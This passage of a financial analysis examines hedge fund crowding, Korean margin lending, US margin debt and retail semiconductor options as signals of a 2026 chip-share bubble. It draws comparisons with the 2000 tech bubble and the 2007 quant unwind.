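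In mid-June Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, a strategist at JPMorgan, warned of a "VaR shock", in which a jump in volatility pushes many investors over their risk limits at once. Their selling makes prices more volatile, which further reduces the positions they can hold. Traders also use the name for a slump in Japanese government bonds in the summer of 2003, when banks with similar limits sold together. A VaR shock would explain why funds that have neither changed their minds nor run short of cash might all sell in the same week, which Cembalest's chart does not explain.

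How fast a VaR shock develops depends on how much history investors use to estimate volatility. Suppose chip shares had a volatility of 2.5% a day before 5 June, when the SOX fell 10.3%. A fund that looks back over 20 trading days would raise its estimate to about 3.4%, so its limit would allow a position of about 75 for every 100 it held before. The fall itself would have reduced the position to about 90, so the fund would have to sell about 15. A fund that looks back over 60 days would raise its estimate only to 2.8%. Its limit would allow 89, so it would hardly have to sell. Several weeks of large moves, which chip shares had in June, would affect such a fund much more than one terrible day.

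Large gains raise volatility just as large losses do. The rally may therefore have pushed some funds towards their VaR limits while they were still making money, which could be another reason for the selling Goldman saw in May.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

The best evidence on what hedge funds do in a bubble is *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004). The paper reconstructs the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the US regulator. It defines technology stocks as the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these stocks made up 31% of the hedge funds' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole stock market.

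The reports leave out short positions, so a fund could also have been betting against technology. To check, the two economists compared funds' monthly returns with those of the segment. A fund that tends to gain when technology shares beat the market is probably a net owner of them. Most types of fund were net owners, and those that used short positions had mainly bet against the market as a whole, much as Goldman's clients did in May 2026.

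Brunnermeier and Nagel compared hedge funds with the market because rising technology share prices increase the sector's share of everyone's portfolio. The funds were most overweight in technology in September 1999, when it made up 29% of their holdings and 17% of the market. The gap then narrowed, even though technology's share of their holdings rose slightly further. Cembalest's chart has no such comparison with the market. Chip companies had a much larger weight in share indices by 2026, so part of hedge funds' record exposure reflects an increase that almost every investor had.

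The funds still held a lot of technology shares at the peak, but they were good at timing their sales of individual shares. One quarter before the price of a technology share peaked, they owned 0.54% of the company on average. By the end of the peak quarter they owned 0.40%, and they sold more afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel infer that the managers knew the shares were too expensive but held them anyway, expecting to sell before less sophisticated investors did. The study covers only 12 quarters, so luck may have played a part.

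Two famous firms illustrate why so few managers bet against the bubble. Tiger Management sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of its main funds in the last quarter of that year, and in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, its manager, Julian Robertson, announced that the fund would close. Soros Fund Management instead raised technology from less than 20% of its stock holdings to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999. It lost money and clients after the peak but survived.

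*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) finds that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers of technology shares between 1997 and March 2000, although mutual funds and investment advisers invested more money. When prices began to fall, institutions sold heavily and private investors bought even faster than before. High hedge fund exposure near a peak therefore doesn't mean that hedge funds will bear most of the losses.

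### The unwind of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful "quant" funds, which choose shares with statistical models, suffered record losses. Most had balanced their longs and shorts so that a fall in the market would not hurt them. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better.

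Competition had made this strategy much less profitable. Its average return before borrowing fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund that wanted to keep earning what it had earned in 1998 with $2 of positions for each dollar of capital would have needed about $9 by 2007. With a ratio of 8 to 1, the simulated fund had these results:

| Date in August 2007 | Return that day | Value of $100 invested on 6 August |
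|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that kept all its positions was down about 7% after four days. If it had sold half of them on Thursday evening to reduce its risk, it would have been down about 16%.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Funds with similar models owned the same shares, so they lost money too, and many then cut their own positions. General bad news is an unlikely cause, because the S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday. Friday's rebound is even stronger evidence against it, because prices would probably have stayed down if investors had learned something bad about the companies.

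The funds' risk models had barely indicated that such losses were possible. David Viniar, then Goldman's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the normal distribution, even one such move should practically never happen. The VaR formula also understates the risk of large losses if its volatility figure comes from a calm period.

Khandani and Lo (2008), in a follow-up also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, examined individual trades and found signs that funds had begun selling in July. They also found that market makers put less capital at risk from 8 August, when sellers needed them most. They describe their account as speculative because it rests entirely on indirect evidence.

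Khandani and Lo think the losses in 2007 were so large partly because few people knew how crowded the strategy was. In June 2026 nearly everyone knew that chip shares were crowded, and many funds had already sold some shares or bought insurance, which could limit losses. But a rebound like that of 10 August 2007 is likely only if the companies' prospects are unchanged. A fall in chip shares could start with forced selling and continue because investors had come to expect lower profits.

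### Severity and timing

High hedge fund exposure is a good reason to expect a larger fall in prices once one has begun. In June hedge funds held more chip shares than ever before, by Goldman's count, and had borrowed heavily to finance their positions. Their selling in the autumn fits this expectation. In October they cut their technology holdings at the fastest pace in at least a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash tech exposure at fastest pace in a decade*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reports that they then reversed all their net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025 in five trading days. These figures don't measure how much of the fall in prices the selling caused, since falling prices also lead funds to sell.

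High hedge fund exposure is of little use for timing the market. Hedge funds' technology holdings peaked relative to the market in September 1999, and technology shares then almost doubled by February 2000. Selling by hedge funds is also an unreliable signal. They had cut their technology holdings earlier in 1999, because some expected the bubble to burst, and then had to buy back in at higher prices.

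Goldman's record reading in 2026 came in the same month as the SOX's peak, but this was clear only afterwards, because a series that keeps setting records gives the same warning every month. *Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early July, chips had been the most heavily sold US sector for four weeks, while exposure to AI remained near its record. At the end of July, the SOX was 23% below its peak (Fortune, 2026).

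Even a rush to sell is a poor guide to the next day's prices. *Hedge Funds Dumped Tech at a Near-Record Pace* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November hedge funds reduced their borrowing at a pace not seen since the Covid crash, just before chip shares jumped 7% in one session. The exposure data available in June was a sound reason to own fewer chip shares or borrow less against them, but investors could not use it to choose the day to sell.

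## Borrowing to buy shares on the Korean exchange

Unlike hedge funds, which borrow from prime brokers, private investors in Korea borrow from ordinary stockbrokers. Cembalest's third chart shows the total of their margin loans, which stood at about 38 trillion won ($25 billion) at the start of June 2026. The total alone is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how far prices would have to fall before brokers began selling their clients' shares.

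### The terms of a loan

Terms vary between brokers. Korea Investment & Securities requires investors to put down at least 45% of the purchase price and lends them the rest, according to its March 2026 client guide, *신용거래(융자,대주)설명서*. The loan lasts 180 days and can be renewed three times. Most clients pay interest at an annual rate of 4.9% if they repay within a week, 8.5% within 15 days and 9.3% after that, and the final rate applies to the whole period. Borrowing 60 million won for 180 days therefore costs about 2.75 million won, which would be unlikely to deter an investor who expected SK Hynix's share price to double.

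The broker checks one number after each day's close:

collateral ratio = value of the account ÷ loan

The minimum ratio is 140%, which is also the threshold the Bank of Korea uses in its analysis. Suppose an investor buys 100 million won of shares with 40 million won of savings and a 60 million won loan. These are the proportions in the broker's example, although its 45% deposit would normally require slightly more savings. The ratio starts at 167% and reaches 140% when the shares have fallen 16%, to 84 million won. With a 45% deposit, the shares would have to fall 23%.

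If the price keeps sliding, events follow a fixed timetable:

1. The shares close at 8,300 won and the ratio is 138%. The broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral.
2. The investor has until the end of the next trading day to pay. By then the shares have closed at 8,100 won and the account is 3 million won short.
3. On the following trading day the broker sells shares in the opening auction.

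To cover a 3 million won shortfall, the broker has to sell 7.5 million won of shares, two and a half times the shortfall, because the sale shrinks the account as well as the loan. After a sale of *x* million won, the account holds 81 − *x* and the loan is 60 − *x*, so the ratio returns to 140% when *x* is 7.5. The broker also has to choose the number of shares before it knows the opening price, so it assumes a price 15% below the last close. It would therefore sell 1,941 shares, nearly a fifth of the holding. At 7,000 won each, the sale would raise 13.6 million won, about four and a half times the shortfall.

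In a harsher example in the guide, the price drops by about 15% a day for three days, and the broker then sells everything at 5,300 won a share. With the example scaled up to the same 10,000 shares, the sale raises 53 million won. The investor loses all 40 million won of savings and still owes 7 million.

Financial News' *A KRW 3 Trillion Forced Sale?* (2026) describes a 38-year-old office worker who thought his loan was modest because it was only a little over 20% of his portfolio. When his collateral ratio fell below the minimum in June, he had no spare cash, and his broker sold the shares two trading days later. The ratio would have been near 500% if his whole portfolio had counted as collateral, so he had presumably pledged only part of it. His broker sold at the close of trading instead of the open, so the timing of forced sales evidently varies.

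At least one broker had relaxed its terms during the rally. Korea Investment & Securities' *신용거래설명서 신.구조문 대비표*, a table of its terms from October 2025, lists deposits of 45% to 60% and minimum ratios of 140% to 160%, with stricter terms for riskier shares. By March 2026 the firm required a 45% deposit and a 140% minimum ratio for every eligible share, and it had doubled the most that one client could borrow, to 4 billion won. In June, brokers began to raise deposits and restrict new loans, according to the Korean financial news site Bloomingbit.

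### How one forced sale leads to another

Forced sales can spread because borrowers bought at different prices. An investor who borrowed 60% of the purchase price gets a margin call when the share falls 16% below that price. If three large groups of investors bought the same share on those terms at 10,000, 9,700 and 9,400 won, their margin calls would come at 8,400, 8,148 and 7,896 won.

1. Bad news cuts the price to 8,300 won. The first group gets margin calls, and many people cannot pay.
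2. Two trading days later, brokers sell the first group's shares. The price falls 3% to 8,051 won, which puts the second group below its limit.
3. After another two trading days, brokers sell the second group's shares. The price falls another 3% to 7,809 won, and the third group gets calls.

The news caused a fall of 17%, and forced sales have so far deepened it to 22%. The two-day delays give other investors time to buy. They also give borrowers time to sell before their brokers do, so some of the selling happens earlier.

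The chain stops if few borrowers have limits just below the current price. An investor who borrowed 60% of the price of a KOSPI index portfolio at New Year, when the index was around 4,200, would have faced a margin call only if the index fell to about 3,500, which is 61% below the record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June. Someone who did the same on 22 June would have faced a call at about 7,650. After a long rally, old loans are therefore fairly safe, and the danger comes from recent ones.

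Regular figures on how close accounts are to their limits would be more useful than the total in Cembalest's chart. The Asia Business Daily's *Ant Debt Investment Hits Yearly High* has such figures for autumn 2020. About 26.5% of margin accounts then had a ratio of 170% or less, so an 18% fall would have brought all of them to the 140% limit or below. Just over half had a ratio of at least 200% and could have withstood a 30% fall.

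### What investors had borrowed by June 2026

The Korea Financial Investment Association, an industry body, publishes the balances. They cover the KOSPI, where the largest companies trade, and the KOSDAQ, which has smaller ones. The table combines the association's figures as reported by Financial News (2026), Bloomingbit and The Asia Business Daily. The 2024 figure is calculated from the growth rate in Korea Economic Daily's *Korea Margin Debt Hits Record as Samsung, SK Hynix Spur Retail Leverage*.

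| Date | KOSPI (trillion won) | KOSDAQ (trillion won) | Total (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | – | – | 16.4 |
| End of 2024 | – | – | about 15.8 |
| End of 2025 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 27.3 |
| 24 April 2026 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 35.5 |
| 29 May 2026 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 38.0 |
| 19 June 2026 | 29.4 | 9.1 | 38.5 |
| 26 June 2026 | 29.3 | 8.4 | 37.8 |

The balance of these loans peaked at 38.63 trillion won on 24 June, the day after the KOSPI's "Black Tuesday". Korean share trades settle two trading days later, and brokers charge interest from settlement, so the balance for 24 June most likely reflects purchases made up to 22 June. If so, borrowing peaked on the day of the KOSPI's record close, before the crash.

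All of the 2026 increase in margin loans was in the KOSPI market, while KOSDAQ loans shrank. According to a Bank of Korea report of 4 June, described by Korea Economic Daily, margin loans on chip shares rose from about 2 trillion won at the end of 2025 to nearly 8 trillion in April. That rise made up roughly three-quarters of the growth in all margin loans over those months. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the carmaker Hyundai Motor were among the most popular purchases.

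At least a sixth of the KOSPI loans outstanding on 19 June had been taken out since 24 April, because the balance had grown by that amount. The proportion was probably higher, since some borrowers had repaid old loans while others took out new ones. The recent borrowers had bought when the index was at about 7,000 or above, so they had the least protection against a fall in prices.

Relative to company size, however, borrowing was heaviest at some small and medium-sized companies. Bloomingbit's *Fear deepens amid the bull run…margin debt hits a record high* reports that investors held 7–9% of these companies' listed shares on margin. Samyoung had the highest proportion in the KOSPI market, at 8.74%. Forced sales would lower these companies' share prices much more than Samsung's, because Samsung has far more buyers on any given day.

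### The forced sales of early June

Korean investors can also buy shares on credit for a few days without taking out a margin loan. They pay part of the price upfront and the rest when the trade settles two trading days later. If they don't pay the rest, the broker covers it and normally sells the shares on the next trading day. This suits people who hope to sell at a profit before the rest is due. Lee (2026) reports in *Forced Liquidations of Retail Investors' Stocks Reach 300 Billion Won* that 1.62 trillion won was outstanding on 8 June, which is about 4% of the total for margin loans.

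The forced sales that made headlines in June were of these unpaid purchases. Financial News' *Investors Using Borrowed Money Forced to Liquidate 169.8 Billion Won* (2026) puts forced sales on 9 June at 169.8 billion won, or 10.5% of outstanding "margin debt". That implies a debt of 1.6 trillion won, which matches the unpaid purchases rather than the 38 trillion won of margin loans. The 169.8 billion won therefore excludes any forced sales on margin loans.

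The KOSPI fell 1.84% on Thursday 4 June, 5.54% on Friday and 8.29% on Monday. *Forced selling nears 170 billion won as margin debt fears become reality* (Hong, 2026) reports that brokers' forced sales of shares that investors had not paid for jumped from 24.3 billion won on Thursday to 166.2 billion on Friday. These sales came to 475.1 billion won over the three trading days from Friday to Tuesday, compared with 196.3 billion over the worst three days of the March sell-off. The average for the year had been about 18 billion a day. The last time brokers had sold more than 10% of the unpaid total in a day was in October 2023, during a scandal over a small paper maker.

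These multiples are large, but the amounts involved are small. By JPMorgan's estimate, foreign investors withdrew about $95 billion from Korean shares between New Year and late June, or roughly 1.2 trillion won per trading day. On the worst day in June, forced sales of shares that buyers had not paid for were about a seventh of that daily average.

Margin loans barely fell. The Korea Times' *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (2026) puts them at 37.8 trillion won on 8 June, down from a record 38 trillion on 29 May. Bloomingbit reports that loans for KOSPI shares rose by 0.3 trillion won over the same period. Because of the settlement delay, these figures probably cover trades only up to 4 June and so can't show whether people borrowed more to buy the falling shares. The 17 June balance, which is late enough to avoid this problem, was 37.80 trillion won, only 0.6% below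 the May record.

The size of the market's fall may explain why so little of the debt disappeared. The KOSPI lost 13.4% between the close on 4 June and the close on 8 June. An investor who had bought the whole index on 4 June with a 60% loan would have ended with a collateral ratio of 144%, just above the limit. An investor with the same loan whose shares fell a little further would have had a margin call. Total debt can also stay steady despite a lot of forced selling if new borrowers replace those who lose their shares, and the Bank of Korea found that new loans, repayments and forced sales had all increased in 2026.

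### Whether borrowing was low

On 25 June, two days after Cembalest's report, JPMorgan's Korea strategists advised clients to buy more Korean shares whenever prices dipped. 赵 summarises their note in *外资出逃、散户爆买！摩根大通详解韩国股市巨震背后的资金博弈*. The strategists raised their 12-month forecast for the KOSPI to 12,500, with 8,000 as the pessimistic case. Korean retail investors had made net purchases of about $80 billion of shares so far that year, and the strategists thought retail investors could keep buying. One reason was that margin loans, though rising, were still low relative to both the market value of Korean shares and the cash in clients' accounts. Three weeks earlier, the Bank of Korea had also concluded that borrowing was not excessive by these two measures.

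Both were right that loans had grown more slowly than the market. KOSPI margin loans rose by 72% between the end of 2025 and 19 June, while the index more than doubled, so loans fell by about a fifth relative to market value. Margin loans also paid for little of the rally. They grew by about $7 billion in the first half of the year, less than a tenth of what retail investors bought.

But the ratio of loans to market value is most reassuring when share prices are highest. If the KOSPI had fallen 21% from its record while loans stayed the same, the ratio would have risen back to its New Year level, and the collateral behind the loans would have shrunk by a fifth.

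The ratio also averages the debt over all shares, including those of people who owe nothing. Suppose investors who borrowed 60% of the cost of their shares own 1% of a market. Their loans equal only 0.6% of the market's value, but if they all bought recently at about the same price, a 16% fall from that price will trigger margin calls for all of them.

Comparing loans with clients' cash has a different flaw, because most of the cash belongs to people other than the borrowers. A borrower can't use another investor's cash to meet a margin call. That cash can pay for the shares a broker is selling, but only if its owner wants to buy while the market is falling. Clients' cash was also shrinking by late August, while margin loans were growing again, according to Financial News' *What if Samsung and SK hynix collapse?* (2026).

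The Bank of Korea pointed to two less comforting measures. Margin loans had risen sharply relative to the money supply, which does not collapse when share prices do. They had also grown by 72.5% in 2025, twice as fast as in the United States or China. On 24 June the country's financial regulator summoned the chief risk officers of ten large brokers and told them to tighten their controls, as Hong (2026) reports in *Margin financing tops 36 trillion won as FSS calls on brokerages*.

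The strategists' evidence supports the claim that margin loans were too small to bring down the Korean market by themselves. It provides much weaker support for buying every dip, because forced sales can still deepen a fall that begins for other reasons. On 28 August the KOSPI opened at 6,847, well below their pessimistic case, although the forecast period had ten months left.

### Evidence from China and Korea

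In *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* (2018), Jiangze Bian, Zhiguo He, Kelly Shue and Hao Zhou used the trading records of individual margin accounts to study forced selling during China's 2015 stock market crash. Some investors had borrowed from regulated brokers, and others from lightly supervised online lenders. The economists measured how close each account was to the limit at which the lender could take control of it. They then compared investors who held the same share on the same day, so that news about the company could not explain why some sold and others did not.

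Investors sold much more heavily as they approached their limits. Shares held mostly by investors near their limits also fell further than others and later recovered, which suggests that forced selling had pushed their prices too low. Khandani and Lo applied the same reasoning to the rebound of August 2007. Accounts with unregulated loans contributed more to the crash than those with regulated loans, even though they held fewer shares in total.

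That last result is a reason to look beyond the loans in Cembalest's chart. Koreans also borrow against shares they already own, and these loans averaged 26.0 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial News (2026). Together with margin loans, they averaged about 62 trillion. Overdrafts at the five largest commercial banks were another 43 trillion won on 8 June. They had risen by 0.6 trillion in two trading days while the KOSPI was falling, perhaps because some people needed cash for margin calls or wanted to buy shares at lower prices. But people also use overdrafts for many other things, and the banks have no pledged shares to sell when the market drops.

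The Bank of Korea found a weak correlation, −0.16, between daily share price falls of 5% or more and forced sales of unpaid purchases, according to Kim (2026), *Margin financing balance reaches 39.4 trillion won, up fivefold in a year*. The correlation with withdrawals from leveraged ETFs was stronger, at 0.32. Both figures are inconclusive because such large falls are rare and brokers sell only after a delay, so a same-day comparison could miss much of the effect. The estimate also leaves out margin loans, which are more than 20 times as large as unpaid purchases.

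### Margin debt in the United States

US investors owed their brokers a record $1.4 trillion, about 55 times as much as Korean investors. Fung (2026), in *Investors Are Piling Into the Barbell Strategy*, a note from the research firm Fundstrat, puts the US debt at about 1.9% of the value of the US stock market, within the usual range of 1.5% to 2.5%.

Cembalest instead measured margin debt as a percentage of M2, the broad money supply. With M2 at between $22 trillion and $23 trillion, the ratio is a little over 6%. Margin debt looks high relative to M2 but ordinary relative to the value of shares, because shares had risen much faster than the money supply. Investors can borrow more against shares that have gone up, so margin debt tends to outgrow M2 in any long rally. A high ratio to M2 therefore partly reflects the rise in share prices, which Cembalest's SOX chart already shows for chip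 makers.

The rapid growth of borrowing is harder to dismiss. US margin debt grew by 54% in a year. Tom Lee, Fundstrat's head of research, ranks this as the fifth-fastest increase in 70 years and sees it as a sign that share prices were becoming more likely to fall. The Asia Business Daily's *Not Yet at the Tipping Point... But Risk Management Must Continue* reports a milder reading from Ilhyuk Kim of KB Securities, a Korean broker. He noted that growth had reached 60% in three earlier cases of excessive borrowing, linked to the market falls of 2000, 2008 and 2022. He concluded that US investors still had some buying power left, but three cases are too few to establish a threshold. Measuring from soon after the April 2025 slump also inflates the 54% growth rate, as it does the SOX's one-year gain.

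Semafor's *Investor debt binge heightens stock volatility* (2026) links US margin debt to the violent swings in Korean shares in late June, but doesn't explain how this borrowing would move prices in Seoul. US shares could also fall somewhat without pushing the ratio of margin debt to market value outside its usual range. If they lost 20% and investors repaid nothing, the ratio would rise from 1.9% to about 2.4%.

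## Retail investors and the surge in semiconductor options

Investors can also buy options to make a large bet on chip shares without borrowing. Cembalest's fourth chart shows average daily premiums on chip options reaching about five times their 2020 level by May 2026.

The chart's title does not mention retail investors, but Cembalest refers to "retail activity in semiconductor options" in the text above it, and he is very probably right that the activity is retail. The figures come from Citadel Securities, a market maker that fills orders for retail brokers and institutions. Scott Rubner, a strategist there, published a note on 28 May, the date in the chart's source line. In a passage about retail investors, *Global Roadshow Insights* (Rubner, 2026) puts premiums on chip options at about five times their historical average. Citadel Securities' *The Return of Momentum and Retail Influence*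 puts these premiums at $1.6 billion a day in May on the firm's own retail platform, more than double April's figure.

The chart therefore almost certainly leaves out hedge funds and other institutions, as well as retail orders that went to other market makers. Citadel Securities estimates, based on shares, that it handles about 35% of US retail trading. It handles about 30% of all US options trading, according to its *Options Trading at Scale*.

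The "2020 average" label is more doubtful. Both notes compare May with the historical average, and retail trading in chip options was almost certainly lower in 2020 than in later years, so five times the historical average would be more than five times the 2020 level. The label may be a mistake for "average since 2020".

### Gains and losses on calls and puts

Suppose a chip share trades at $100. A call and a put, each with a fixed price of $100 and one month to run, cost $8.30 apiece. A standard US contract covers 100 shares, so either contract costs $830, while the shares themselves would cost $10,000. These are the returns on the final day:

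| Final share price | Return on the share | Return on the call | Return on the put |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | −20% | −100% | +141% |
| $100 | 0% | −100% | −100% |
| $110 | +10% | +20% | −100% |
| $120 | +20% | +141% | −100% |

The call's buyer loses the whole $830 premium if the share ends where it started, and 40% of it if the share ends at $105, but can't lose more than the premium. Option buyers haven't borrowed from a broker to make the bet, so they don't face the forced sales that Korean margin borrowers do.

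### Why premiums rose faster than trading

When an option's fixed price is close to the current share price, its premium is roughly:

premium ≈ 0.4 × share price × volatility × √time

The formula measures time in years and uses annual rather than daily volatility. Implied volatility is the volatility that makes the formula match an option's actual premium. The formula uses 0.4 because a call pays out about 0.4 standard deviations on average if the final price is normally distributed around today's price.

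The $8.30 in the example assumes a volatility of 72%. That was about the average implied volatility of the ten largest chip companies in mid-2026, up from 32% in 2016, according to Citadel Securities' *The Toolkit Expands* (2026).

Suppose a share doubles from $100 to $200 and its implied volatility rises from 48% to 72%. The price of a one-month call rises from $5.54 to $16.63 per share, so investors who trade the same number of contracts will generate three times the premium.

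Rubner reports that retail investors traded about 2.7 times the average number of chip contracts in May 2026, so the average contract must have cost about 1.85 times as much as usual. The Decoder describes options trading in chip shares as five times its 2020 level, which is true of the money spent on premiums but not of the number of contracts. May was also less of a break with the past than it looks on the chart, since the number of contracts was about 15% above its previous peak in June 2024 and premiums were about 25% above a record from March 2024. The SOX was at around 5,000 in March 2024, so that record was not a sign of a lasting peak in chip shares.

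Even so, 2.7 times the average is a surge. Trading in all US options grew much more slowly, averaging 72.8 million contracts a day in the second quarter, up 19% from a year earlier, according to *State of the Options Industry* (Schwartz, 2026).

Premiums understate in one respect the size of the bets people were making. Nearly half of the retail options that Citadel Securities handles now expire on the day of the trade, up from 13% in 2021. By the formula, a one-day option costs about 22% as much as a one-month option, so the $830 that buys one monthly contract would buy four or five daily ones, with four or five times the exposure to the share.

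### Bets on a rise and bets on a fall

The chart also shows gross premiums. If someone buys a call for $830 and later sells it for $1,200, the total rises by $2,030. Puts count as well, and so do calls that shareholders sell to earn income. A high total could therefore reflect optimism, fear or just frequent trading.

Retail investors were mostly optimistic about chip stocks in May, trading 2.2 calls for every put on Citadel Securities' platform. Xu (2026), in *Upside Chasing in Tech Stocks Surges to Covid Extremes*, reports independent data from the exchange operator Cboe on ten large technology companies, including the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. More than 52% of new retail option positions in these companies were purchases of calls, up more than 15 percentage points from a month earlier. This was the highest proportion since the "meme stock" craze of 2021, when retail investors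 rushed into a few companies they had discussed online.

In June, chip premiums reached another record, $1.9 billion a day, but Citadel Securities' *The Toolkit Expands* attributes the record mainly to purchases of puts. Citadel Securities' *1H 2026 Market Structure & Flows* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports that calls made up about 75% of June's chip premiums. Both can be correct if calls made up at least 80% of May's premiums, because puts would then account for most of the increase between the two months. An updated version of Cembalest's chart would have suggested even more exuberance on 23 June, although many investors had begun to buy protection or bet on a fall. The move into puts continued in July, according to *Traders on Defense* (Becher and Weiss, 2026).

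### How dealers' hedges move share prices

When retail investors buy calls, the seller is usually a market maker, or dealer, such as Citadel Securities. Dealers want to profit from the gap between buying and selling prices without betting on the share price, so they hedge. The size of the hedge depends on the option's delta, which is the change in the option's price when the share price changes by $1. For the $100 call in the example, delta is about 0.54 when the share is at $100. Delta rises with the share price because the call becomes more likely to pay out.

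1. Investors buy calls on 100,000 shares. The dealer buys 54,000 shares, so that a small rise in the price earns as much on the shares as it costs on the calls.
2. The share soon rises to $110 and delta to about 0.71. The dealer now needs 71,000 shares and buys 17,000 more.
3. The share drops back to $100, and the dealer sells those 17,000 shares.
4. The share falls to $90 and delta to about 0.34, so the dealer sells another 20,000.

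The dealer buys after rises and sells after falls, which pushes the price further in the same direction. Traders call this position "short gamma", gamma being the rate at which delta changes. A dealer who has sold puts is also short gamma, and has to short more shares as the price falls. The puts bought in June could therefore have amplified a fall, as the calls bought in May could have amplified a rise.

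When investors as a group sell more options than they buy, dealers own the options instead, and their hedging damps price moves. A dealer who has bought the same calls starts by shorting 54,000 shares. If the price rises to $110, the dealer shorts another 17,000, and buys them back if the price returns to $100.

Total options trading therefore doesn't show whether hedging steadies prices or destabilises them. *Flow Fragility* (Rubner, 2026) reports that it steadied chip shares for much of April and May. Other investors must have been selling dealers enough options to outweigh what retail investors bought. Part of this steadying effect disappeared in mid-May, when many options expired, including $59 billion on Micron, the most for any single company. An even larger expiry, covering about $8.3 trillion of shares and indices, was due on 18 June, and Citadel Securities expected it to make prices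 more sensitive to buying and selling. But neither note gives dealers' position on 5 June, when the SOX fell 10.3%, so it is unclear whether hedging made that fall worse.

*Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* (Ni, Pearson and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence that market makers move share prices when they adjust their hedges, apart from any effect of the information that option trades contain about a company. Andrea Barbon and Andrea Buraschi studied the 300 shares and indices with the most money in open options between 1996 and 2017, according to a news report republished by SpotGamma, a seller of options data. They found larger price swings on days when dealers were short gamma. Barbon and Buraschi link the effect to large imbalances in illiquid markets, where there are few other buyers and sellers. The effect is probably weaker for Nvidia, one of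 the most heavily traded shares in the world.

Net retail buying was also far smaller than the premiums in Cembalest's chart. On days in May when the Nasdaq-100 rose, retail option orders leaned towards buying by only 1.7%, according to Citadel Securities. If chip options had the same imbalance, net purchases were about $27 million out of $1.6 billion a day. Dealers would have to buy about $180 million of shares to hedge that amount of one-month calls. For the same amount of one-day calls, they would have to buy about $760 million of shares, most of which they would sell again by the close.

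Total US share trading averaged $1.08 trillion a day in May, according to MEMX's *Retail Active in AI Infrastructure; Growth in Zero-Day Options Volume* (2026). The estimate of retail option buying is rough and covers only new positions opened by one firm's retail customers. But it suggests that such buying could more easily move a single stock sharply on a busy afternoon than explain an 88% rise in the SOX in one quarter.

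### Put/call premiums

One of the signals Cembalest lists without a chart is a "collapse in put/call premiums". Puts usually cost more than calls that are equally far from the current share price, because more investors want insurance against a fall than against a rise. Traders measure this difference, called skew, in implied volatility. If a put with a strike price of $90 has an implied volatility of 50% and a $110 call has one of 44%, the skew is six points. If heavy buying then lifts the call's implied volatility to 49%, the skew shrinks to one point, even though the put's price hasn't changed.

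By mid-May, the skew on one-month options was at its flattest in over a year, which Rubner attributes to investors chasing gains. Two weeks later, investors were paying extra for calls on 55% of S&P 500 companies, the highest proportion in more than a decade.

Implied volatility normally falls when prices rise, because investors become less anxious. In May, however, the Nasdaq-100's implied volatility rose on nine of the roughly 11 days when the index gained, or about 82%, compared with a long-run average of 21%. The figure in Citadel Securities' half-year review is lower, at nearly 70%. Strong demand for calls is a likely explanation for the unusual rise in volatility.

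"Collapse" is a strong word, however, for a skew at a one-year low. Puts on individual shares had become cheap only relative to calls, not in absolute terms. At the start of June, the average implied volatility of single shares was close to a one-year high of 45%, while the VIX, which measures the implied volatility of the S&P 500, was only 15.8%, according to *Single Stock Volatility Jumps to a Record vs. the VIX® Index* (Xu, 2026).

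Rubner thought that rising prices, rising volatility and a flat skew together tended to indicate euphoria. He remained optimistic about US shares over the medium term, but advised clients to buy protection while it was relatively cheap. Buying protection seems a more sensible response to the signal than selling.

Pan and Poteshman found that individual shares with few puts traded relative to calls outperformed those with many by more than 1% over the following week, after adjusting for risk. They attribute this to option traders who had information not yet reflected in share prices. Retail investors who buy calls on Nvidia because it has gone up are unlikely to have such information, so the finding gives little reason to follow them. It does show that low demand for puts is not bearish in itself. However, the study compares shares with one another over a few days, so it provides little evidence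 about a whole sector over several months.

### What retail option traders earn

Retail investors lose money on options on average. They lose 5–9% on those they buy around earnings reports, and 10–14% when the market expects an unusually volatile reaction, according to *Losing is Optional* (de Silva, So and Smith, 2023).

- They pay for more volatility than they get. Since the premium is proportional to volatility, someone who pays for 72% and gets 65% can expect to lose about 10%.
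- Dealers' buying and selling prices are far apart. An investor who buys an option at $8.50 and can sell it only at $8.10 is down almost 5% before the share has moved.
- They react slowly once the company has reported.

*Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) cites an estimate by Bryzgalova and colleagues that retail investors lost about $2.1 billion on options between November 2019 and June 2021, plus another $6.4 billion in trading costs. Trading costs therefore made up about three-quarters of their total losses.

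Retail investors may have done better in the spring of 2026, since many calls on chip companies had large payoffs. Citadel Securities calls June the most profitable month on record for chip options on its retail platform, with about $76 million "collected per day". It doesn't define the figure, which may be investors' proceeds from selling options, before subtracting what they paid for them.

Poor returns on options also don't show that chip shares were too expensive, because an investor can overpay for a call on a reasonably priced share.

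### Retail buying of chip shares

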